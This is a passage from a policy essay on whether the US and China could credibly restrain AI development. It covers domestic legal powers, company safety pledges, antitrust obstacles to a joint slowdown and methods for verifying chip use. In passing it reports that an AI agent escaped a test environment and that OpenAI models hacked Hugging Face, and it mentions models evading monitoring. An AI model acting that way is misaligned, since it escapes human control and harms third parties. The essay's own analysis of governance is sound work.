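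American officials could read the essay as a sign of real concern, because it was part of a debate within the Chinese Communist Party, and frightening Chinese officials about AI would be a roundabout way to deceive Washington. But American officials could also suspect that China, which is behind in AI, wanted to persuade the United States to slow down. The essay would be stronger evidence of concern if the party then limited China's own most advanced AI projects.

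Trump's statements were also easy to make, and they changed quickly. On 14 September he called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced a task force on superintelligence under the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

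Because Trump had been so dismissive, his acceptance of guardrails was more informative than the same words from a politician who had always favoured them. Creating the task force went beyond words, but it did not oblige any company to slow down. Chinese officials could conclude that Trump was starting to take the danger seriously, or that he was saying different things to different audiences. His position had moved several times in about two months, so the type shift problem, usually associated with a new president, can also arise under a single one.

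The new American chip controls were much more costly. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department required companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to obtain licences for advanced chips. According to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), data centres anywhere in the world would also need a licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. American chipmakers stood to lose sales, and China threatened countermeasures.

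These costs showed that the United States was willing to compete with China, which is different from being willing to restrain itself. The rule reduced China's access to computing power without limiting what American companies could build. A government that wanted to win the AI race would have good reason to issue it, and so would one that wanted a safety agreement but did not trust China yet. The rule is therefore weak evidence of which kind of government the United States has.

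The timing looked hostile, but it could be explained in other ways. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, described a Commerce Department under pressure at home after reports that it had failed to stop chip smuggling. It also noted that Trump often takes or threatens action against Chinese technology before meeting Xi, so Beijing could have seen the rule as a bargaining tactic. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported divisions within the administration over chip sales. The Treasury, whose secretary was also preparing the AI talks, helped write the rule. Chinese officials therefore had plenty of public information about American policy, but could draw several different conclusions from it about what Trump wanted.

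Xi's decision to meet Trump anyway may have been a more useful signal than the *Qiushi* essay, because Xi risked looking weak by welcoming a president who had just tightened controls on China. But Xi had reasons to keep talking whether or not he intended to restrain Chinese AI. He was also hosting the wider summit, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed an unfinished tariff deal among the issues still facing the two countries.

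## Can governments commit on behalf of private AI firms?

Trump and Xi could both sincerely want restraint and still fail to deliver it, because private companies train most of the leading AI models. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so if the United States and China agreed to cap training runs, OpenAI and DeepSeek would have no duty to comply until each government imposed the cap through its own law. An illegal run by a company would not automatically be a breach by its government. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state answers for private conduct mainly when it directed that conduct, or when it had a duty to prevent it and made too little effort to do so. A government could therefore blame a rogue company, as South Korea blamed its scientists, and its rival would have to decide whether to believe it.

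### Satellites and chemical plants

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes it harder for governments to disown what their companies do in space. In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed that only states be allowed to operate there. The United States refused, because AT&T launched its own communications satellite that year. Article VI was the compromise. It lets companies operate in space but makes each state responsible for its own companies' activities there and requires it to provide "authorization and continuing supervision". A similar article in an AI treaty would stop the US government from disowning a training run by xAI, or the Chinese government from disowning one by Alibaba.

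Responsibility gives a government a reason to supervise its companies, but some will still evade that supervision. In December 2017 the Federal Communications Commission refused to license four tiny satellites made by Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, because they might be too small to track. Swarm launched them from India a month later anyway. The commission fined Swarm $900,000, and SpaceX bought the company in 2021.

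The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by opening private plants to international inspectors. Companies that handle more than set amounts of listed chemicals must declare them, and inspectors visit about 240 commercial sites in a normal year. China has accepted hundreds of inspections. The United States was slower to allow them. The treaty took effect in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the implementing law until October 1998, and inspections of American commercial plants began only in 2000.

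That law also narrowed what the United States had promised in the treaty. American plant owners can refuse entry until the government obtains a warrant. The president can block any inspection on national security grounds, although the treaty gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection, which one member demands when it suspects another of cheating. As a condition of ratification, the Senate also forbade inspectors to send samples to foreign laboratories. A rival that read only the treaty would have overestimated what the United States had agreed to.

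American chemical manufacturers supported US ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty restricted trade in some chemicals with countries outside it, and the industry estimated that staying out could endanger $600 million a year in sales. An AI agreement could give companies a similar reason to cooperate by restricting trade in chips or AI services with countries that refused to join.

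A court might read such a law narrowly, as the Supreme Court did with the chemical weapons law in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond had put toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband, and the woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the chemical weapons law, but the Court held that Congress had not clearly meant it to cover a local assault. Three justices would also have limited Congress's power to carry out treaties. A cap on huge training runs is fairly safe from that objection, because Congress can regulate a national industry without relying on a treaty. Congress would still have reason to define the forbidden runs precisely, since a court might otherwise read the cap narrowly.

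### What Washington can impose now

The main federal policy on advanced models is voluntary. On 21 May 2026 Trump rejected a draft executive order that would have required a 90-day government review before release, according to The Next Web. The order he signed in June asks companies to offer their models up to 30 days early. Officials use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the order covers, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) quotes a clause that bars reading the order as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

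By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was nevertheless calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. A company that depends on the government for contracts and export permits may not feel free to decline. The administration had still not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticised the order for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding accountability in court. A president might use this pressure to enforce a promise to China, but Chinese officials could not look up the rules, and the next president could apply the pressure differently.

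Early in 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic to get it to loosen its terms of use, which restricted mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to the Cato Institute, the Pentagon said it might label the company a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence.

LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from a legal think tank, identifies that act and four other existing powers as the most promising for overseeing AI.

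| Existing power | What it could do | Why it falls short of a cap on training |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Require reports on training runs | Congress designed it to get things made, not to stop companies making them |
| Export Administration Regulations | Require licences to send chips or models abroad | A run in the United States may involve no export |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block dealings with foreigners in an emergency | It needs a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the deal |
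| Conditions on federal money | Impose safety terms on contractors | A company can turn the money down |
| Federal Trade Commission's consumer powers | Punish false safety claims | A company that promised nothing has broken no promise |

Biden's revoked AI order used the Defense Production Act to collect the company reports. Stopping a training run would stretch the act much further. Lawfare describes the act's powers to compel companies as a poor fit even for a dispute over AI safety guardrails, since they were designed for steel mills and tank factories. The act's power to allocate resources is broadly worded, but presidents have barely used it since the Korean War, according to LawAI. Much of the act also expires unless Congress renews it.

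LawAI concludes that a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation. In Congress, a bipartisan bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Its sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI models hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, without anyone intending it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and give AI companies a legal duty of care. Either bill could help enforce an agreement about dangerous models. But a power to block a release or shut down a system is not a power to cap training, so a company could still train a model above the cap and use it internally.

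### Courts, states and lobbyists

A president who tried to impose a cap without Congress would probably lose in court. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a strike, even during the Korean War. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) bears more directly on international commitments. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of 51 Mexicans who had not been told of their right to consular help, and George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. The Supreme Court agreed that the country had an international obligation, but held that neither the ruling nor the president's instruction bound Texas without a law from Congress, and Texas executed one of the men, José Medellín, in August 2008.

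A law from Congress would also face legal challenges. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of the litigation risks, predicts that companies would have little success with claims of unequal treatment, but that requiring approval for each model may raise questions of fair procedure. Restrictions on publishing research or model weights would be more vulnerable than a cap on training, because developers could challenge them as limits on speech. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Foreign inspections would raise the warrant problem again, and companies whose trade secrets leaked might demand compensation.

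These obstacles delay a commitment, but a limit that survives them is easier to enforce. A company that has lost in court has few arguments left for ignoring the rule, and a judge can fine it or order it to stop. If OpenAI spent a year fighting a cap in court, Chinese officials would also have evidence that the cap was real and that the company expected to lose something by obeying it.

Enforcement still depends on the president. In April 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously on 17 January 2025. Three days later Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and repeatedly extended the delay until a deal closed in January 2026. Courts rarely make the executive enforce a law against a third party, so if Congress wanted an AI cap to bind presidents as well as companies, it would have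 to give others the right to sue.

States have moved faster than Congress. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is too small to enforce a cap under the compliance condition from the first section. If an illegal run were worth $100 million to a company, the fine would deter it only if the chance of timely detection were above 99%. If the government could also stop the company from using the model, costing it a further $399 million, the required chance of detection would fall to 20%.

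California cannot make a treaty with China, but its reporting rules could give an American promise some legal support. Trump tried to get rid of such laws with a December 2025 executive order, but Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) argued that the order could not do so because only Congress can override a state law. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the Senate draft would override state AI laws, and a bipartisan House draft would do so for three years. If Congress overrode the state laws without adding strong federal rules, it would weaken the legal basis for an American promise abroad.

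Industry lobbying has slowed legislation too. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. In 2025 a group of investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Other companies want stricter rules. Amodei asked for mandatory testing in June 2026, though *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to protect its own position. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, replied in August that a regulator would handicap the United States because China "will not adopt the same constraints" (Fortune, 2026). An agreement that China visibly kept would answer Sacks's objection, so a treaty might make domestic regulation easier to pass.

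### What Beijing can impose

China requires companies to register generative AI services before offering them to the public. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, had registered 302 by the end of 2024. Companies also need ordinary telecoms licences, which the state can withdraw. But the 2023 registration rules exempt models not offered to the public, so they would be no better than the American order at detecting a secret training run. To cover such runs, Beijing would need to write new rules or instruct companies directly.

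A direct instruction from the Chinese government would probably work at first. Party committees operate inside most large Chinese companies and have a say in politically sensitive decisions. State investors have also bought 1% stakes, known as golden shares, in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, and the ByteDance stake came with a board seat. The authorities can also pressure executives personally. In November 2020, shortly after Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech, the authorities stopped his company Ant Group from listing its shares two days before trading was due to begin. In 2025 some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to hand in their passports.

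China has no single AI law. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. Such standards could cover training as well as release, which would fill the gap in the registration system. But the announcement was a plan, and the State Council had included an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 without producing the law.

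### Where control slips

China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining is a useful test because mining, like AI training, uses specialised chips and a lot of electricity. The University of Cambridge's estimate of China's share of world mining fell from 34% in June 2021 to zero in July, then recovered to about 21% by January 2022. The estimate relies on miners' apparent internet locations, which they may disguise, so some of the fall and recovery may not be real. Miners can also spread their machines across small sites, while the largest AI training runs need thousands of chips close together. Even so, a sizeable industry seems to have survived a ban that had the leadership's clear support.

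Local governments in China sometimes have reasons to overlook violations. They compete for investment, and officials' careers have long depended partly on economic growth. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. The subsidies supported Beijing's goal of replacing American chips. Under an AI cap, though, the same provinces would have expensive data centres to fill and might be slow to report a tenant that broke the rules.

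Smuggled chips are weaker evidence that Beijing cannot control its companies, because buying them breaks American law and the Chinese government may not object. But smuggling shows that companies can obtain large numbers of chips that appear in no official record, and inspectors would start from those records. A cap on training runs inside China would also not cover chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A treaty would need to cover what a country's companies do abroad as well as what happens on its territory, just as Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty covers what companies do in space.

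Chinese companies also sometimes risk angering regulators. In June 2021 the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, although regulators had reportedly urged it to wait. They opened an investigation two days later, removed its app from Chinese stores and eventually fined it about $1.2 billion. The penalty would frighten most companies, but it came only after Didi had done what the regulators wanted to prevent. Likewise, a company that trained a forbidden model would already have it when the investigation began.

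### What the companies have promised

AI companies have also made their own commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later.

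By March 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published frameworks, according to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. xAI's was only a draft. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none in July 2026. Being willing to stop was a harder part of the promise than publishing a document, and several American companies have since weakened their pledges to do so, as described earlier.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed commitments organised by an industry alliance with close ties to the government. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models before release and be more open about risks, but they did not define a level of danger at which they would stop. Those ties could make the promises easier to turn into rules, but because of them a foreign government cannot tell whether the companies or the state would decide when to ignore the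 promises.

### A speed limit for AI

The most ambitious company proposal came from OpenAI. On 30 November 2026, Brockman and Sam Altman, its chief executive, called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards. They wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that "we must make deliberate choices about the kind of world we want to build". The week before, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity as a measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training.

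A language model's perplexity measures how well it predicts text, and better models have lower perplexity. It is e raised to the model's loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next in a passage. If a model gave two successive words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, its loss would be 2.3 and its perplexity 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from METR who thought perplexity was a better basis for limits than computing power, because developers keep getting more from the same number of chips.

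Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic four days later. He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that loss misses what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for solving problems. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit") reports his comparison of four OpenAI models on a combined score of ability:

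| Pair of models | Pretraining loss | Ability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also thought that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. He thought a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that stray from what people intend. He suggested also tracking the finished model's abilities, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

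Kaplan's objections are convincing against using loss as the only measure, and they would apply to a treaty too. A government that capped loss would have to trust a figure from inside the company, whereas outsiders can at least estimate chips and electricity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI's proposal also did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. OpenAI said that it had paused work on its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost". The pause is better evidence of willingness to stop than the proposal is, but it was one company's response to an accident, not a rule that others had to follow.

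### Is it legal to slow down together?

American companies that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI on behalf of paying customers across the country. They argued that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

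The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites a July statement by senior AI employees about the "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The employees gave this pressure as their reason for asking governments for a coordinated slowdown, but the plaintiffs treat the statement as early evidence of a conspiracy.

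The plaintiffs would have to prove an actual agreement, and four executives praising the same idea in public may not be enough. If the plaintiffs did prove one, safety would be a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court left it to Congress to decide when competition is harmful.

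The suit discourages the kind of agreement that could limit AI without new legislation. In his essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for safety talks, while Altman said companies need not wait for one. The Defense Production Act might help, because it lets companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The Trump administration used this procedure for medical supplies during the Covid pandemic, and that part of the act does not expire with the rest. But the president would have to want such an agreement, and Trump rejected the September calls for regulation. If Congress imposed a cap directly, companies would not need to agree with one another. Chinese companies have much less to fear from private lawsuits if the government tells them to coordinate.

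### Speed, durability and visibility

China can probably bind its companies faster than the United States can. In July 2021 it banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, and within months an industry worth tens of billions of dollars had largely collapsed. The United States took three years to let inspectors into chemical plants under a treaty that the industry supported. An American president can move quickly by pressuring companies informally, but a company willing to go to court could probably resist an informal cap on training.

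An act of Congress should last longer, because the next president cannot repeal it alone and companies would have built their plans around it. It may not last much longer, though, since a president can decline to enforce it, as Trump did with the law requiring TikTok's sale or ban. Chinese pressure on companies has also faded when the leadership's priorities changed. After 2022, as the economy slowed, officials eased their campaign against the technology industry, and in February 2025 Xi met Jack Ma and other entrepreneurs and encouraged them. Private tutors, meanwhile, had kept working underground despite the 2021 crackdown on their industry.

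The American system is also easier for a rival to watch if the limit comes from Congress. Chinese officials could read the law, follow the lawsuits and see whether the government had fined anyone. They can learn much less from an unpublished framework like the one under Trump's June order. American officials can see the results of some Chinese interventions, such as a cancelled share listing, but a party committee's instruction to stop a training run could remain secret, and so could a later instruction to resume it.

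An agreement could reduce both problems by taking effect only after each government had published binding rules for its companies and shown them to the other. The Chemical Weapons Convention had no such condition, so the United States was a member for more than a year before US law required American chemical companies to comply with it.

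## Does regime type still matter once the use of computing power can be verified?

If inspectors could measure how each country used its AI chips, a rival would no longer have to guess whether a party committee had secretly let a training run resume, or whether an American president was enforcing a cap. The measurements would mean the same thing under any form of government. Regime type could still matter, depending on how good the measurements are and what they miss.

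### Why count chips?

A developer needs data, algorithms, electricity and chips to train an advanced AI model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends tracking the chips. Electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up so little space that inspectors would have to search almost everywhere. Advanced AI chips have fewer uses, and a large training run needs thousands of them for months.

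Few companies can make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC fabricates almost all the most advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory the chips need. Inspectors at these companies' plants could track each new chip to a data centre. China also makes its own AI chips, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

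Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but found the buildings for only 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites, so governments with inspectors and spies should do better. Still, hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

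### Four checks and six methods

Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' job into four checks: that a declared training run happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared data centres ran no other large jobs, and that there are no undeclared data centres. A cheat will try to get past the weakest check. If the chances of detection are 95%, 90%, 90% and 20%, the chance of catching a careful cheat is about 20%.

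They propose six methods, each of which could in principle cover all four checks:

| Method | What it examines | Access it needs | Readiness | Main unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code, data and models each chip uses | Chips that both sides trust | Limited versions exist | Making them secure against a hostile state |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Devices attached inside the data centre | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Matching the traffic to the declared work |
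| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Sensors near the chips, and a secure computer to repeat samples of the work | Needs more research | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything staff know | Regular private meetings with staff | Could start soon | Staff may be loyal or know too little |
| Interviews | Anything staff reveal by accident | Staff who answer agreed questions | Could start soon | Staff may lie well |
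| National intelligence | Anything spies can find | No consent needed | In use already | Convincing other countries |

Security features in chips would give inspectors the clearest view but may be the hardest to trust. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of such features. If existing chips turned out to be insecure, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Sensors outside the chips avoid some of this difficulty, but inspectors then have to infer what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get round all three technical methods without substantial further research.

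The other three methods rely on people, so they need little new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, so a forbidden project of that size would be hard to keep secret. But projects may need fewer staff as AI takes over more of the research.

### What could inspectors use first?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long it would take to prepare methods for locating chips, ruling out large training runs, and confirming that the model in use is the one that passed a safety test.

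| Method | Goal | Access it needs | Preparation time | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registering and counting chips | Locate chips | Inspectors in data centres | Under 1 year | Millions of chips already sold |
| Chips that report their location | Locate chips | No visits to the data centre | 2–4 years | Protecting the secret key that identifies each chip |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | Rule out large runs | Inspectors and cameras, but no code | Under 1 year | New training methods may need less communication |
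| Repeating samples of declared work | Rule out large runs | Code and data, in a data centre both sides trust | 1–5 years | Building such a data centre |
| A tamper-proof controller beside each chip | Rule out large runs | The chips themselves, to fit it | 2–5 years | Secure design and mass production |
| A secure area that identifies the model | Confirm which model passed a test | Chips with secure areas | 1–4 years | Current chips may be too easy to attack |

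The limits on connections rely on the fact that thousands of chips must exchange a lot of data during a large training run, while a small group can run a trained model to answer users' questions almost independently. Inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate freely while restricting the links between groups. The developer could still sell a text service without showing anyone its code, though the limits might also block permitted uses that need more data, such as video.

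Scher and Thiergart stress that governments can often make up for immature technology by granting more access. For example, an inspector who can read the code doesn't need a sophisticated sensor. But relying on access makes an early agreement harder for a government that fears inspectors, because the methods available soonest tend to put foreigners inside its data centres or in private meetings with its staff. Several of the less intrusive methods are years away.

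### What researchers tested in 2026

Researchers have since begun to build some of these tools, mostly on a small scale. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip. Their software was 97% accurate at distinguishing training from running a model and from work unrelated to AI, even for models it had not seen before. The step in which training updates a model's weights was especially easy to recognise. They then tried four ways of disguising training. An improved detector caught at least 99% of the attempts for three of the four, but it was less reliable against the fourth, which anyone trying to cheat would therefore choose.

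Even a detector with a small error rate could produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are forbidden, and a detector catches all 10 but also flags 3% of the permitted ones. Inspectors would get about 310 alarms, and only one in 31 would be genuine. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as cheating, but that a cheat could blame a malfunction if they were too forgiving. He wants both sides to test the equipment for false alarms and agree in advance how to investigate them.

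*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a method that uses readings chips already produce and doesn't slow them down. It is better suited to a cloud company that trusts its own equipment than to inspectors in a rival's data centre, who could not be sure the readings were genuine. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) instead uses separate sensors to measure the current flowing into an H200 chip.

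Other projects are working on whole racks or clusters. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record all data entering and leaving a cluster, though it is not meant to find undeclared chips. The hardware company Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that repeats samples of the work done on a rack of H200s. The start-up Lucid Computing is letting a government-funded team attack its monitoring equipment and publish the failures as well as the successes. Those published failures may be more informative than Amodo's optimistic claims, because Amodo sells this kind of engineering.

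*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests practising verification on American export controls. For instance, an auditor could direct a live video tour of a foreign data centre to check that restricted chips were where the buyer said. Inspectors would gain useful experience, but China is the main target of those controls, so Chinese officials might come to see these tools as a way of holding their country back.

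*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Both judgments seem fair, but most of the technical evidence so far comes from single chips and pilots, and the hardest task, detecting undeclared data centres, has been tested little.

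### How much would better detection narrow the gap?

Under the condition in the first section, a government complies when d > G / (G + C), where d is the chance of timely detection, G is the gain from cheating and C is the loss if caught. If G is 100, a government that would lose 100 if caught complies when d is above 50%. A government with weaker penalties at home, which would lose only 50, complies when d is above 67%.

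Suppose inspections have a 30% chance of exposing a violation each year. They then have a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) of missing it three years in a row, and so a 66% chance of catching it within three years. That is enough to deter the government that would lose 100, but not quite enough to deter the other.

In an open society, an insider or a journalist might also expose the violation. If the chance of such a leak is 20% a year, independently of the inspections, the combined chance of detection in a year is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%. The table shows how much the leaks add as inspections improve:

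| Yearly chance of detection by inspectors | With no leaks | With a 20% chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 44% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% |
| 90% | 90% | 92% |

Good inspections cut the open society's advantage from 14 percentage points to 2. With a 90% detection rate, they would also deter both governments even if nothing leaked.

A very tempting breakthrough would change this. If it raised G to 900, the two governments would comply only if d were above 90% and 95% respectively, so domestic costs would hardly matter, as with the deep treaties discussed earlier. At 92%, the open government would comply and the other would not, but nobody could estimate these chances accurately enough to rely on that margin. Foreign penalties would help much more. If other countries could add 900 to the cost of being caught, both thresholds would fall below 50%.

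These calculations assume that the chances stay the same from year to year, that the cheat knows them, and that leaks and inspections are independent. In practice, inspectors could use a leak to decide where to look, which would make openness more valuable. The calculation for three years also assumes that detecting a violation in the third year is soon enough, which is doubtful for AI. If a forbidden training run took only four months, inspections with a 30% yearly chance of success would catch it about 11% of the time, and leaks would raise that to only about 18%. Occasional inspections would be too slow, so the agreement would need cameras and sensors that worked continuously.

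### What still depends on the government

Verification still depends on someone agreeing to admit inspectors. An American company might demand a warrant, or a president might refuse access on security grounds, as US law on chemical weapons inspections allows. Chinese leaders could order access much faster, but could also withdraw it without a public debate. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and announced the next month that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Monitoring that protects confidential information might make consent easier to obtain. Lawfare notes that a computer program, unlike a human inspector, can be designed to forget everything except the agreed result, though the problem of trusting the equipment would remain.

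Regime type probably matters most in the search for hidden data centres, because openness makes them easier to find. Satellites reliably spot facilities that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI's search also relied on permits and company documents, which are easier to obtain in the United States than in China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail as forbidden models come to need fewer chips.

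The problem would be smaller if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory. They would then only need to find the chips made before the agreement, and those would gradually wear out or become obsolete. But a government that planned to cheat could build up a hidden stock of chips before signing.

Insiders would also face very different risks in the United States and China. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit an office secured by the inspectors, all for the same length of time, so that their own government could not identify a whistleblower. Scher and Thiergart suggest offering asylum. These measures might help, but China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover any documents or data related to national security, and informants' relatives would still live there. An American who told foreign inspectors about a classified military project could also go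 to prison. The American advantage is therefore greater for violations by companies than for secret government projects.

Better monitoring would not make a new leader keep an agreement, as the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal showed. It would at least show that a successor had changed course, because expelling the inspectors or switching off the sensors would itself be a warning. The usefulness of that warning would depend on how many chips the new leader had inherited. A government with 100,000 chips that had promised not to use them for training could start a forbidden run almost at once, while one that had agreed to own only 10,000 would first have to get more.

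### After detection, what?

In a 1961 article called "After Detection—What?", the strategist Fred Iklé argued that detecting a violation would not deter a government that expected no serious response. The chance of detection therefore has to be multiplied by the chance that other governments respond firmly, r. If an unanswered breach costs the cheat nothing, even at home, the compliance condition becomes

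d × r > G / (G + C)

With d at 90% and r at 50%, the product is 45%, too low to deter either of the governments in the example with G at 100. Raising d to 99% would increase the product only to 49.5%, while raising r to 80% instead would increase it to 72%, enough to deter both. Once detection is good, spending money on better sensors may add less deterrence than having a believable plan for responding.

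When a violation is reported, the regime type that matters is that of the cheated government. Democracies were slow to respond to Russia's missile violations, but the United States might respond too quickly to a doubtful report of an AI violation. Companies that had lost money under a cap would be eager to hear that China had broken it, and they might push a president to act. Chinese leaders could respond without persuading a legislature, or they could keep quiet about a violation that would embarrass them for having signed the agreement.

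Governments have long been reluctant to accuse powerful states. AMC Insights (2026) observes that they have not demanded challenge inspections when a violator was protected by a great power. It proposes an AI organisation whose inspections would start automatically when electricity use, chip sales or other data looked suspicious. No government would then have to make an accusation, but governments would still have to decide how to respond to the findings, and the United States and China can each veto action by the UN Security Council.

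Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting an explanation, then moving to a focused investigation, a temporary pause at the suspect data centre and limited penalties. They also suggest that a government is probably not behind a company's violation if it reports the company before inspectors find out, but probably is if it should have noticed and said nothing. China's tight control of its companies would make ignorance a less convincing excuse for Beijing than for Washington.

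### How long would a limit on computing power last?

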